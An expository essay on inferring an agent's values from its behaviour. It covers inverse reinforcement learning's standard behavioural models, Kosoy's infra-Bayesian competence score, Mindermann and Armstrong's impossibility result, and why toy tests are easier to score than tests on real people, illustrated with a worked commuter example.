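# Toy and real-world tests of theories that infer an agent's values from its behaviour

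## Inferring values from behaviour, and the problem of checking the answer

Value inference means trying to work out what an agent wants by watching what it does. Economists do a form of this when they infer a shopper's preferences from her purchases, and biologists do when they ask what a foraging bee is after. Computer scientists have built a family of algorithms for it, called inverse reinforcement learning. Value inference also matters to researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems pursue what people want, because if a machine could infer human values from human behaviour, nobody would have to write those values down. All these methods produce a claim about what the agent wants, and researchers then have to check whether it is right.

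In 2022 a team in SERI MATS, a training programme for newcomers to alignment research, posted *Project proposal testing the IBP definition of agent* on the forum LessWrong. The team had a month for the project and wanted to test a mathematical definition of an agent that the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy had framed in a theory called infra-Bayesian physicalism (IBP). A companion formula assigns the agent a utility function by weighing how well the agent performs according to a candidate function against how complicated that function is. The team planned work ranging from thought experiments about odd near-agents to empirical demonstrations of finding an agent's utility function. Kosoy replied that demonstrations in the real world would be "a programme for many people working over many years", and advised the team to pick one first step. The team said it had only meant an artificial toy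 setting, and agreed that empirical demonstrations looked very difficult.

The two sides settled the matter in a couple of lines. The team later published *Finding Goals in the World Model* (August 2022), which mentions a very small working implementation. One team member afterwards wanted more empirical tests of the definitions, especially in examples that would carry over to neural networks. Some vocabulary is needed to explain why a toy setting is so much easier than a real one, and how much a success there is worth.

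### A commuter and two trains

A footnote in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) mentions a traveller who can reach the same place by a direct train or by a route with a change, which is slightly faster if the connection holds. The following figures are invented. The direct train takes 40 minutes. The other route takes 34 minutes if the connection holds and 54 if it fails, which happens one morning in five, so it averages 38. An observer watches a commuter for a hundred mornings and sees her take the direct train on 80 of them.

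Her *policy* is the rule that says what she does in each situation. There is only one situation here, and the rule seems to be "direct train, with probability 0.8". Her *behaviour* is what the policy produces, in this case the hundred mornings. Her *utility function* scores outcomes by how much she wants them. Suppose she dislikes both travel time and changing trains, and let c be the number of extra minutes she would accept to avoid one change. A direct trip then scores −40, and a trip with a change scores −(38 + c) on average. Value inference here means finding c, which the observer doesn't know.

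To infer c from a hundred mornings, the observer needs a *behavioural model*, which is an assumed rule by which a utility function produces a policy. The observer can then work out which values of c would have led to the recorded mornings under that rule. Different rules give different answers, and for the commuter the differences are large.

### Inverse reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The standard setting is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each next state given the current state and action, and a *reward function* that scores each step. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 shrinks later rewards, so the utility of a whole history is r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ and so on. Ordinary reinforcement learning uses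 the reward function to look for a good policy, while *inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) tries to infer the reward function from the policy or from a record of actions.

Ng and Russell (2000) first stated the problem formally in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They assumed that the observed agent behaves optimally and worked out the full set of reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. Two of their three algorithms require the complete policy. The third needs only a finite set of observed trajectories, which is closer to what an observer would have. Even assuming optimal behaviour, they found what they called degeneracy: a large set of reward functions fits the same policy. A reward of zero everywhere always belongs to that set, since it makes every policy optimal. Ng and Russell therefore added heuristics that favour reward functions under which the observed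 policy most clearly outperforms the alternatives. These heuristics let the algorithm choose a reward function but don't guarantee that it is the agent's own. The underlying issue is called *identifiability*, meaning whether the behaviour, given the assumptions, fits only one utility function, up to differences that don't matter.

Ramachandran and Amir's 2007 method combines prior knowledge with evidence from the expert's actions to produce a probability distribution over reward functions. The distribution preserves the ambiguity that a tie-breaking rule would hide by selecting one function.

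### The three standard behavioural models

Most IRL algorithms rest on one of three behavioural models, which Skalse and Abate therefore call the standard ones.

The oldest is *optimality*, under which the agent only takes actions that are best by its own utility function. An optimal agent mixes two actions only if they are exactly tied, so the observer must conclude from the commuter's 80–20 split that 38 + c = 40, and that she would give up exactly 2 minutes to avoid a change. If she had taken the direct train every morning, the observer could conclude only that c is at least 2.

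*Boltzmann rationality* allows for mistakes. Write Q(s, a) for the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. The probability that the agent picks a is then

P(a | s) = exp(β·Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β·Q(s, b)),

where the sum runs over every action b open to the agent in s. Every action has some chance, and better ones have more. The number β sets how reliably the agent picks the better option: near zero it chooses almost at random, and at high β it is close to optimal. For the commuter, odds of four to one mean that β·(c − 2) equals the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39. If the observer takes β to be 0.5 per minute, c comes out at 4.8 minutes. If the observer takes it to be 0.1, c is 15.9. The data are the same in both cases, and both fit them perfectly.

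*Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) cites work that uses this model to explain bets and the attention people give to adverts, as well as a theoretical argument for it. According to the argument, an agent that starts out indifferent between its actions, and has limited energy for finding out which are best, will do best by following a Boltzmann policy, where β represents the energy. But the formula is flawed because the odds it gives between two options depend only on the values of those two, a property known as the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Suppose the railway runs a second direct train, identical to the first except for its paint. The formula now gives odds of 4 to 4 to 1, so the commuter's chance of going direct rises from 80 to 89 per cent, though she has no more reason to go direct than before.

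The third model is *maximum causal entropy*. The agent maximises its discounted reward plus a bonus at each step, equal to a weight α times the entropy of its choice, which measures how random the choice is. For a single decision this gives the Boltzmann formula again, with β = 1/α. The two models differ when one decision leads to another. Suppose the commuter can read or doze halfway through either journey. On the direct train her choice makes no difference, but on the other line she will sleep past her change if she dozes. Ignoring discounting, the entropy bonus adds about 0.69α to the value of the direct train, because both options remain open. It adds almost nothing to the value of the other route if missing the change is bad enough. The Boltzmann model includes no such bonus, because Q is calculated as if she will choose perfectly from the next step onwards, even though the formula allows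 for mistakes at every step. Skalse and Abate use their train example to make the point that someone who knows she is fallible may sensibly prefer the route where a mistake does less harm, and that the entropy term roughly captures this.

All three are simple, and nobody in the field takes them for a full account of how people act. When the assumed model differs from how the agent actually acts, the model is *misspecified*. For example, a commuter might not mind changing trains at all, so that c is 0, but wrongly believe that the connection fails every other morning. She would then expect the faster route to average 44 minutes, 4 more than the direct train. With β at about 0.35, she too would go direct on four mornings out of five. An observer who assumes her beliefs are accurate will infer a dislike of changing that she doesn't have, and watching her on more mornings at the same station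 won't correct the mistake.

IRL is the best-known form of value inference, though there are others. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) discusses a definition by MacDermott and colleagues. Under this definition, a decision is goal-directed with respect to a utility function to the extent that the hypothesis "this decision optimises that function" predicts it well. Their standard illustration is a mouse in a small grid that must go left or right and may or may not be after the cheese. Psychologists have also long modelled how people guess each other's goals. Davidson and colleagues (2025) point out that earlier models of this kind used much simpler objectives than people really have, such as reaching one of a few target locations. Like IRL, all of these theories infer something the observer never sees.

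### Copying an agent, or learning what it wants

How much an error in the inferred values matters depends on what they will be used for. In *imitation learning*, also called apprenticeship learning, the aim is to do a task as well as an expert does, and the inferred reward function is a means to that end. In *preference elicitation*, the aim is to know what the agent wants. Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that the inferred preferences don't have to match the expert's real intentions in imitation learning, provided that they help the learner, while in elicitation that match is the goal.

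A method can copy an agent's behaviour very well and still reveal little about its values. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) proved that their algorithm finds a policy that performs close to the expert's, as measured by the expert's own unknown reward function, even though it may never recover that function. This is enough for flying a helicopter or parking a car, but a successful copy is weak evidence that the algorithm has identified what the pilot or driver cares about.

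A ticket-booking program that copies the commuter will buy a direct ticket on most mornings, whichever value of c its designers believe in. Suppose the railway then closes the direct line and puts on a bus that takes 50 minutes with no change. Her past choices don't show whether she should take the bus or the train with a change. If c is 4.8, the train is equivalent to 42.8 minutes of travel without a change, so she is better off on the train. If c is 15.9, it is equivalent to 53.9 minutes, so she is better off on the bus. Two accounts of her values that agreed about every recorded morning now lead to opposite advice. In their longer paper, Skalse and Abate show that this problem is general. With any of the standard models, provided the model is correct, the remaining ambiguity is harmless if the inferred reward is used in the environment where it was learned, but there is no guarantee that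 the reward will carry over to a new environment.

Kosoy's proposal aims to elicit the user's values, though its later name, "Physicalist Superimitation", suggests imitation. Her overview *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) uses that name and describes the protocol as designed to learn the user's values reliably and act on them. A test of the protocol would therefore need to check whether a machine has learned those values, not only whether it can reproduce the user's past actions.

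### What a test needs

A test of value inference needs a claim that could be false, an agent to observe, a *known utility* (the agent's true utility function, which the tester has but the inference method doesn't), and a score for how far the inferred function is from the true one. The known utility is the hardest of these to obtain. Without it, the tester can still check whether the method predicts behaviour, but the observers who put c at 4.8 and at 15.9 would both pass that check.

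Suppose instead that a programmer simulates the commuter in a few lines of code, with c set to 5 and β to 0.5, to test whether a given method can recover c to within two minutes from a hundred mornings. On average, the simulated commuter takes the direct train on about 82 of them. A method with the right β returns roughly 5. A method that assumes β = 0.1 returns about 17 and fits the record just as well. The programmer can see that the second method is off by 12 minutes because the true value is in the code, but nobody could look up the true value for a real commuter.

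Building the agent this way gives the tester the surest knowledge of its utility function, because the tester wrote it. This is what the SERI MATS team meant by a toy setting, a small artificial world with few states and actions in which the tester controls the agent, its beliefs and its utility function. The drawback is that the agent has only the quirks someone thought to give it.

A tester can also pay a volunteer to make choices in a simulated commute. If she earns 10 pence for every minute saved and loses 50 pence for every change, c is 5 as far as the money goes. Her choices will reflect real human habits and misjudgements that no programmer could write. But she may also find the changes tedious or want to be done by lunch, and the payment scheme doesn't record those wants.

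A researcher can also train a neural network on a chosen reward function and then check whether a method can recover that reward. *Understanding Planning in Neural Networks*, a talk hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes work along these lines, which involves building toy models of how a network might represent its rewards and testing whether interpretability probes (tools that read a network's internal activity) can find the reward embedded there. However, the researcher knows for certain only which reward was used in training. The network may have come to pursue that reward or something else that coincided with it during training, and the inference method was meant to distinguish between those two cases.

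## Turning a theory into claims that a test could refute

In *Project proposal testing the IBP definition of agent*, the SERI MATS team hoped that Kosoy's theory would fix some of the largest problems in IRL, and planned to show this eventually with an IRL method that works robustly. The team expected its first attempts to fail, and planned to start over with what it had learned each time. This is a reasonable way to run a project, but it leaves unclear what a failure would show. The code might contain a bug, the team might have picked a poor approximation, or one part of the theory might be wrong and the rest right. To learn about the theory from an experiment, a tester has to decide beforehand which of the theory's claims it tests.

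Theories of value inference involve claims of roughly five kinds.

| Claim | What would count against it | What can settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiability: full knowledge of the behaviour leaves one utility function, up to differences that don't matter | Two functions that differ in a way that matters and fit the same policy equally well | One counterexample refutes it; only a proof establishes it |
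| Convergence: the more capable the agent, the fewer utility functions fit | Ever more capable agents for which the range of candidates stays wide | A proof or a counterexample on paper; experiments show only a trend |
| Robustness: a slightly wrong behavioural model gives a slightly wrong answer | A small fault in the agent that causes a large error | An experiment for one particular fault; a proof for all faults of a given size |
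| Usefulness: a second agent that acts on the inferred utility does better for the first agent than the first does for itself | A loss to the first agent, by its known utility | An experiment for one setting; a proof for settings in general |
| Odd cases: thermostats, committees and lookup tables get sensible verdicts | A verdict that hardly anyone would accept | A calculation, and then a judgement about the result |

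Claims about a limit are the hardest to test, because every agent anyone can build falls short of the limit. Kosoy's theory involves all five kinds of claim.

### The competence score and the rule for guessing utilities

Kosoy has one formula for how competent an agent is by a given utility function, and another for guessing the utility function from that competence. The *competence score* is

g(G | U) = −log₂ Pr[ U(π) ≥ U(G*) ], with π drawn at random from ξ.

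G is the agent, considered as a program, and G* is the policy that the program carries out. ξ is a probability distribution over all the policies that could have been in its place. U(π) is the utility that would result if π ran in place of G*, with the same inputs and outputs, and U(G*) is the utility that results from G* itself. Pr[…] is the chance that a randomly drawn policy does at least as well as the agent. The minus sign and the logarithm turn a small chance into a large score, so g is 10 bits if one random policy in 1,024 does at least as well. If U gives every outcome the same value, every policy does as well as the agent, and g is 0.

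The rule for guessing utilities is

P(U) ∝ 2^(−K(U) + g(G | U)).

P(U) is the probability that the agent has utility function U. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the observer calculates the right-hand side for every candidate and scales the results to add up to 1. K(U) is the *description length* (or Kolmogorov complexity) of U, the number of bits in the shortest program that states it. Each extra bit of description length halves a candidate's weight, and each extra bit of competence, g, doubles it. A utility function that takes 30 more bits to state must make the agent look 30 bits more competent to get the same weight. The difference g − K(U) also measures the degree to which the program is an agent.

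Kosoy is more confident in the definition of g than in the second formula. She told the SERI MATS team that she was pretty optimistic that the definition is close to correct, though people could quibble over the details. She was also optimistic that some rule along the lines of the second formula is right, but the one she had written down was her best guess after a short time thinking, and she was "far from confident it is correct". So if that rule picks the wrong utility function for a toy agent, the test refutes a formula that Kosoy already doubts, and the definition of g may still be correct.

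She said she would be much more confident if non-trivial theorems showed that the rule meets some intuitive requirements, and she described two. The first would show that if an agent has a very high g, an observer can infer the long-run behaviour of its utility function almost unambiguously. The second would show that if another agent infers this agent's utility function and then optimises it with some advantage, such as being able to observe more, the original agent ends up better off in the long run than it could have made itself. She advised the team to begin with the "cartesian" versions of the theory, in which a fixed boundary separates the agent from the world, because they are simpler and the physicalist theory will build on them.

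### Any reward function fits any policy

An observer needs assumptions beyond the agent's behaviour to derive even the first of these theorems. Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function. They assumed that the observer knows the environment and the agent's policy perfectly, so further observation would add nothing. The observer then has to split the policy into a reward function R and a *planner* p, their term for a behavioural model. The pair (p, R) is compatible with the observed policy π if p(R) = π, that is, if p turns R into π.

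Their theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. To prove it, let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives.

Suppose the commuter takes the direct train every morning. She may hate changing trains and choose what is best for her, love changing trains and reliably choose what is worst for her, or have no preference and simply take the direct train. All three accounts fit the record perfectly. They would still fit if the observer watched her on every line in the country, because each can include a planner that produces her choices on those lines too.

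Mindermann and Armstrong distinguish their result from the ambiguities that IRL researchers already knew. Multiplying a reward function by a positive number doesn't change which behaviour is best, so that ambiguity is harmless. Other ambiguities disappear if the observer can watch an optimal agent in a wide enough range of environments. But the ambiguity that comes from not knowing how irrational the agent is may remain however many environments the observer adds.

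### Why a preference for simplicity doesn't help

Infinitely many theories fit any set of data, and scientists usually cope by preferring the simple ones. Mindermann and Armstrong therefore asked whether an observer could do the same, and choose the planner and reward function that together have the shortest description. They constructed three pairs that fit any policy π and that nobody would accept as an account of a person:

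- a planner that always returns π, with a reward of zero everywhere;
- a greedy planner, which takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for doing what π does and 0 for anything else;
- an anti-greedy planner, which takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the negative of that same reward function.

Running the planner of any fitting pair on its reward function produces π, so no fitting pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for π. But a programmer who has π can build each of the three absurd pairs from it in a few lines, so these pairs are within a small constant of the shortest description that any fitting pair could have. A similar argument shows that an observer who goes by simplicity can't tell a reward function from its opposite. If we flip the sign of the reward function and have the planner flip it back before planning,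 the behaviour stays the same and the description grows by a few bits at most.

The proofs apply to any programming language in which a few basic operations, such as negating a function or searching for a maximum, have short programs. Some condition like this is necessary because description length depends on the language, and someone could design a language in which the single symbol 0 stands for the correct account of human values.

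To conclude that simplicity favours the absurd pairs, Mindermann and Armstrong also need the sensible pair to be considerably longer than the absurd ones, which they argue for but do not prove. A sensible account of a person would have to state how strong each of her biases is and explain, for example, why an irrelevant number seems to sway what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It would also have to specify what counts as a mistake, and people disagree about that between cultures, within cultures and from one occasion to the next. Finally, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple recipe without finding one. This is decent evidence, but someone could still find one. Even then, the problem of the flipped sign would remain, because that part has a proof.

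Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that inferring values requires "normative assumptions", which are assumptions about the reward function or the planner that no observation can supply. They point out that people judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time and often agree, so people must share some of these assumptions.

### Kosoy's reply

Kosoy takes the opposite view, that behaviour can reveal a utility function, at least if the agent is capable enough. Her reply depends on scoring a utility function by how much competence it explains minus the length of its description, rather than on finding the shortest combination of planner and reward function.

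A contrived utility function can give 1 for doing exactly what the policy π does and 0 for anything else. Stating it requires stating π, so K(U) is about equal to K(π). If ξ gives more weight to simple policies, the competence score g can't be much higher than K(π), because ξ then gives π itself a probability of roughly 2^(−K(π)) or more, and π always does at least as well as π. So g − K(U) is about zero, and the contrived function gets no credit. A utility function gets credit when it is short and few simple policies do as well by it as the agent does.

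The other absurd pairs also do badly under this rule. If the reward is zero everywhere, all policies tie and g is 0. If an agent is good at pursuing U, almost any policy scores at least as well as the agent on the negative of U, so g is also close to 0. The rule can therefore distinguish a utility function from its negative, which simplicity alone could not do.

None of this contradicts the theorem. Kosoy narrows the possible explanations of an agent's behaviour by assuming that the agent tends to be good at getting what it wants. That is a normative assumption in Mindermann and Armstrong's sense, since the commuter who loves changing trains and always chooses badly would leave the same record. A programmer could build an agent like her in a few minutes, and applying the rule to it would give the wrong values. The dispute is about whether the assumption suits the agents people care about.

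The proviso about ξ matters a great deal in a toy test, where the easy choice is to draw policies uniformly. Suppose the agent has n actions at every step and the tester draws action sequences uniformly. Each further step makes a random match n times less likely, so the contrived function gains log₂ n bits of competence per step. Its description stops growing once it contains a complete copy of the agent's program, so the contrived function wins on a long enough record.

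### Goal-directed intelligence, and an objection to it

Kosoy had the argument about contrived functions with other researchers under a forum note in which she defined a different quantity, *goal-directed intelligence*. She used the letter g for this too, but it doesn't count policies. Write I for it instead. A policy π has goal-directed intelligence of at least I if there are some beliefs ζ and some utility function U such that every policy π′ that does at least as well as π, judged by ζ and U, satisfies

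C(π′) ≥ D(ζ) + C(U) + I.

C measures complexity, which includes description length and can also include computing time and memory. D(ζ) measures how far the beliefs depart from a standard set that favours simple worlds. Without D(ζ), someone could encode the whole policy in the beliefs by supposing that the agent expects a catastrophe whenever it deviates from that policy.

The competence score depends on what share of policies match the agent, and goal-directed intelligence depends on how complex the simplest matching policy is. If a simple policy matches the agent, goal-directed intelligence is low, and so is the competence score, because a random draw that favours simple policies will select that policy fairly often. Kosoy's 2023 overview of her research lists later versions of both measures and leaves whether they agree up to a constant as an open problem.

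A commenter on the forum note objected that anyone can turn a policy into a utility function by adding a few lines of wrapper code that give reward only as long as the agent has done exactly what the policy would do. The policy is then never much more complex than the utility function, so the gap that the definition requires can't exist. Kosoy replied that this is true of such contrived functions, which is why her definition discards them. For other utility functions, the gap can be large. For instance, the rules of chess fit on a page and checking who has won is easy, but working out how to win takes an enormous amount of computation.

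The example also shows a weakness in her answer, because the gap depends on penalising programs for the computation they use. A short program can contain the rules of chess and an instruction to search through every possible game. Kosoy saw this problem when she wrote the note, since "the optimal policy for U and ζ" is itself a description of the policy and is only slightly longer than a description of U and ζ. At first she concluded that she had to penalise computing time. She later corrected this, because an agent whose beliefs cover every computable world faces a problem that no program can solve exactly, so the short description no longer amounts to a program. A commenter on the 2023 overview argued that a short program could still come extremely close. Kosoy agreed that the point was important and said she expected the version without a penalty for computing time to be only a toy model.

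The difficulty is worse in a small artificial world, where a computer can try every policy. A program can then produce the optimal policy by stating U, describing the world and searching. This program is longer than U by at most the length of the search routine and the description of the world. If ξ favours short programs, g − K(U) can't rise much above that extra length, however well the agent performs. A tester can avoid this limit by penalising computing time, or by drawing policies uniformly and guarding against contrived functions in some other way. In either case, a score from a toy world means little unless the tester says how she measured complexity and how she chose ξ.

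### Does the answer become unique as the agent improves?

In a forum note, Kosoy conjectures informally that "Intelligent agents have well defined priors and utility functions", where priors are an agent's starting beliefs. For the formal version, suppose a policy has very high goal-directed intelligence by one pair of beliefs and utility function, (ζ, U), and equally high intelligence by another pair. The conjecture is that someone who acted optimally on the second pair would lose almost nothing as measured by the first. For any tolerance ε, there should be a level of intelligence above which the loss stays below ε.

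Another commenter objected that this wouldn't let anyone infer U from actions, because two different utility functions could still have the same optimal policy. Kosoy answered that he had misunderstood the intent. She didn't necessarily need to recover U, only to produce behaviour that optimises it, and if the observed agent were already optimal, an observer could do that by copying it. She hoped for results about an agent that does as well as possible with limited computing power, where the observer's task is to do the same job with more. She added that she thought her formal statement of the conjecture was false, though another version might work.

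The 2023 overview contains a new version of the conjecture, this time about AIXI. AIXI is Marcus Hutter's idealised agent, which maximises expected utility with beliefs that cover every computable world. The conjecture was that if AIXI would follow the same policy for two different utility functions, then near any given history the two functions differ only in scale and starting point. A reader found a counterexample by changing the utility function so that everything after an action the agent never chooses is worth 0. The agent still has no reason to choose that action, so its policy stays the same even though its utility function has changed. Kosoy agreed that the conjecture as stated was obviously false, and suggested some possible repairs.

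The uniqueness claim has failed, or probably failed, in both of its precise forms, and it took only a few minutes' thought each time, not an experiment. The counterexample also shows that even a perfect agent's behaviour is weak evidence of how it values situations it always avoids. In a toy world, a tester could build a series of increasingly capable agents with the same utility function and see whether the range of candidates narrows. If it stayed wide for situations the agents reach, that would be a bad sign for the theory, though a defender could always say that the agents weren't capable enough.

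### Faults in the agent

To check robustness, a tester can give the agent a fault that the assumed behavioural model leaves out and measure how much less accurate the inference becomes. Mindermann and Armstrong cite work by Evans and colleagues, who showed that an observer who assumes mistakes are random can infer the wrong values from an agent that keeps repeating the same mistake.

Kosoy's competence score needs no formula for how often the agent slips. It assumes only that the agent does better by its own utility function than most other policies would. Even this assumption can fail when the agent has false beliefs. The commuter described earlier mostly takes the slower train because she underrates the connection. By her real utility function, a random policy would usually do as well as hers, so g is close to zero. She looks competent by the utility function of someone who hates changing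 trains, so the rule favours that one. In the more general versions of the theory, the observer infers the agent's beliefs together with its utility function and counts the complexity of both. The candidates then include the true account, along with many more false ones.

One toy agent of this kind is enough to refute a claim that a method works when the agent has false beliefs. Showing that the method works despite every small fault requires a theorem, and Skalse and Abate have proved some for the standard behavioural models.

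Kosoy also doubts that human irrationality is as deep a problem as others claim. She points out that people recognise irrational behaviour as irrational, and behave differently once they learn about it, which suggests that the mistake was never part of what they wanted. Mindermann and Armstrong draw nearly the opposite lesson from a similar observation. They describe a study in which Slovic and Tversky asked people for the rational answer to the Allais paradox, a well-known puzzle about choosing between gambles. People gave different answers, and some changed their minds when the experimenters argued for one of them. Mindermann and Armstrong take this to show that a person's idea of a mistake depends partly on what she happens to have heard. An experiment would favour Kosoy's reading if people who heard the arguments on both sides came to agree, and still agreed a year later.

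### A helper that acts on the inferred utility

The second theorem Kosoy wants, about an agent that optimises another agent's utility function, is the easiest of her claims to test, because a tester who knows the utility function can add up the results. The results still need care. The simulated commuter whose true c is 5 goes direct on about 82% of mornings. If each change counts as 5 extra minutes, her journey averages about 40.5 minutes. A booking program then chooses for her, with the one advantage of knowing each morning whether the connection will hold.

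If the program has correctly inferred that c is 5, it books the change when the connection holds, for a total of 34 + 5 = 39 minutes, and the direct train otherwise. Its average is 39.2 minutes. If it has wrongly inferred that c is 17, it books the direct train every day, and its average is 40 minutes. Both programs do better than the commuter. The second does so despite getting her values badly wrong and never using its extra information, because it makes none of her random slips.

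Kosoy similarly says that IRL researchers usually aim for behaviour that is as good as the original agent's, or better only because it is less noisy, whereas she wants a helper that pursues the same goals significantly better. A fair test would therefore compare each program with a commuter who never slips and averages 40 minutes. The program with the right value of c beats this commuter by 0.8 minutes, and the other program only ties.

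Kosoy also acknowledges a tension between her two theorems. An observer can presumably infer a utility function more or less perfectly only if the agent's g is extremely high, but such an agent is already close to optimal, so a helper can improve little. At a lower g there is more room for improvement, but errors in the inferred utility may cancel the gain. The theorem therefore gives the helper an advantage. This could be extra actions or observations, though she finds that somewhat disappointing because she wants an AI that also helps by thinking better. It could also be more computing power.

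The prospects are much worse with no assumption about the behavioural model. Mindermann and Armstrong apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues about *regret*, the true utility that someone loses by following one policy instead of the best one. For any policy the helper follows, its regret under some reward function is at least half of the largest regret possible in that environment. Every reward function fits the observed behaviour, so the helper can't rule that one out by watching.

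### Thermostats, lookup tables and committees

Nobody can look up the true utility function of an odd case such as a thermostat, so the researcher decides in advance what a sensible verdict would be and then checks whether the theory gives it. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), the source of MacDermott and colleagues' definition, proves that the measure meets a list of such requirements and calculates it in small experiments.

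A very short program describes a thermostat's behaviour. If ξ favours simple policies, g can't be much higher than the length of that program, so the thermostat scores at most a few bits for any utility function, even "keep the room at 20 degrees". By Kosoy's measure it is barely an agent, and most people would accept that. *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* mentions three more awkward cases: a robot that only twitches, an agent that always chooses A and a policy that acts at random. The agent that always chooses A also scores low if ξ favours simple policies. If the tester draws policies uniformly, it scores as highly goal-directed, because "choose A as often as possible" is easy to state and almost no random policy does it as well. Kosoy conjectures that chance is unlikely to produce an intelligent policy, even though it easily produces a complicated one. Testers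 could look for exceptions by sampling policies, but only a proof would show that exceptions are rare in general.

Lookup tables are harder to judge. *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* compares two programs that play noughts and crosses perfectly, one by searching ahead for the best move and the other by looking its moves up in a stored table. If the rules are reversed so that three in a row loses, the searching program still plays perfectly, but the table loses to almost anyone. Kosoy's measure depends only on the policy, so the two programs must get the same score in the ordinary game, where their policies are the same. If the tester counts the reversed game among the situations that a policy covers, the policies differ and the scores can too, so the verdict depends on how wide a range of situations the tester includes.

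A committee may have no single utility function. Suppose three members rank three options as ABC, BCA and CAB. By majority vote the committee prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and no scoring of the options fits all three votes. A method that confidently assigned this committee one ranking would fail the test. Kosoy considers a related worry, that a human may consist of several agents with different wants. She replies that the theory may need extending, or that the agents may cooperate well enough to behave as one, and that she would rather start with the simplest model and see where it fails.

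## Why tests on real behaviour rarely settle the question

Most people who work on value inference want to learn the values of real people, but testers who apply a theory to records of real behaviour usually can't tell whether its answer is right. If the answer looks wrong, they can't tell which part of the theory to blame. These problems remain even though data is plentiful. Steinhardt and Evans, in a 2017 essay on misspecified IRL, point out that Facebook's logs alone contain trillions of data points, and that videos, history books and literature describe a great deal more behaviour.

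### Nobody has the true utility function

Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, wanted to compare ways of inferring what people want when those people are still learning a task. They write that, ideally, they would have compared each method's results with the true reward functions of real people. They had no access to these, so they ran all their experiments on simulated people.

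A tester can instead ask people what they value, but their answers are only a second measurement of the same hidden quantity and may share the errors of the first. The commuter who underrates the connection is an example. An observer who assumes that her beliefs are accurate and that β is 0.35 will estimate c, the time she would give up to avoid a change, at about 6 minutes. Suppose the tester checks this by asking her how slow the direct train would have to be before she switched. She says 44 minutes, because she expects the other route to take that long. It actually averages 38, so her answer also puts c at 6, even though her true c is 0.

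Paying people to answer carefully doesn't remove the problem. Kőszegi and Rabin (2007), in *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*, describe an experiment in which Giordano and colleagues asked heroin addicts to price a dose of a substitute drug at a set time in the future, using real money and real drugs. All were long-time addicts, and the future situation was the same however they felt when asked. Yet those who had recently had a dose paid significantly less than those who were craving one. At least one group was misjudging its future wants, and a tester who took the prices as the true utility would get two different utilities for the same dose.

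### Good predictions can come from wrong values

A tester without the true utility function can still check whether the inferred one predicts behaviour. Steinhardt and Evans show that this check can mislead badly when the behavioural model is wrong. In their main example, Alice has a tedious task to do, such as writing a paper. Doing it lowers her utility by 1 unit, but if she finishes within nine days she gets a reward R, which shrinks very slightly with each day she delays. A rational agent would do the work on the first day or never, but Alice does it on the ninth.

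People often do this with things they care about, and *hyperbolic discounting* is one explanation. A hyperbolic discounter marks down rewards and costs steeply over the first few days of delay and more gently after that. Suppose R is 4, it arrives two days after the work, and Alice divides the value of anything d days away by 1 + d. Working today is then worth −1 + 4/3, or about 0.33. Working tomorrow is worth more, at −1/2 + 4/4, or 0.5. So she waits, and the next morning she makes the same calculation. On the last day, the only alternative is never to do the work, which is worth 0, so she starts.

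Steinhardt and Evans ran the inference with two behavioural models. The first assumed that Alice was optimal apart from random slips. After six days of waiting, it gave a high probability that R was less than 1, meaning that she didn't care enough about the task to do the work. An observer using this model would have expected her to keep waiting, and would have been right for two more days. When she did the work, the estimate of R jumped back to roughly its starting value, because the only explanation for the whole nine days under this model was a lot of random slips. The second model allowed for hyperbolic discounting and never gave a high probability that she didn't care.

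That repair worked because they knew which bias to add. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, ask what happens if a list of known biases leaves out an important one. An observer could try to learn the biases from the data too, but unless she limits what they can be, Mindermann and Armstrong's result applies.

A wrong account of someone's values can even predict her behaviour better than the right one. Imagine someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve an important goal on the hundredth. An observer who thinks she enjoys boring tasks predicts 99 of the 100 days correctly, while one who understands her goal but slightly misjudges how she pursues it may predict only 98. Steinhardt and Evans think it is reasonable to object that a closer look would reveal the goal, since people study differently for an exam than for pleasure, but they recall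 a similar hope in linguistics. Linguistic theory implied that models with a tree-like grammar should be best at predicting the next word, but when they wrote, models that ignored grammar and treated text as a plain sequence did better.

A short cut to the goal would expose the error about the boring task, because she would take it while the first observer would predict more boredom. But some errors would survive a change of circumstances. Steinhardt and Evans describe Bob, a long-term smoker who would keep smoking even if a fully effective treatment were available, perhaps because he is in denial or thinks he would relapse anyway. The theory that Bob values smoking predicts what he does across a wide range of situations. Most people would still say that he is addicted and that a helpful assistant shouldn't offer him cigarettes. They are relying on knowledge of addiction that they couldn't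 get from observing Bob further.

### The tester doesn't know what the person knew or could have done

Someone walks to a café and finds it closed. An observer who assumes she knew the opening hours will conclude that she wanted a walk. The tester can't observe beliefs any more directly than values, so he or she has to guess what the person believed and what options she thought she had.

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) examines what happens when a robot is wrong about which options a person considered. In its example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping catches her eye and she doesn't notice the cheaper packet beside it, which contains more peanuts. A robot that assumes she compared the two will infer that she likes flashy wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts.

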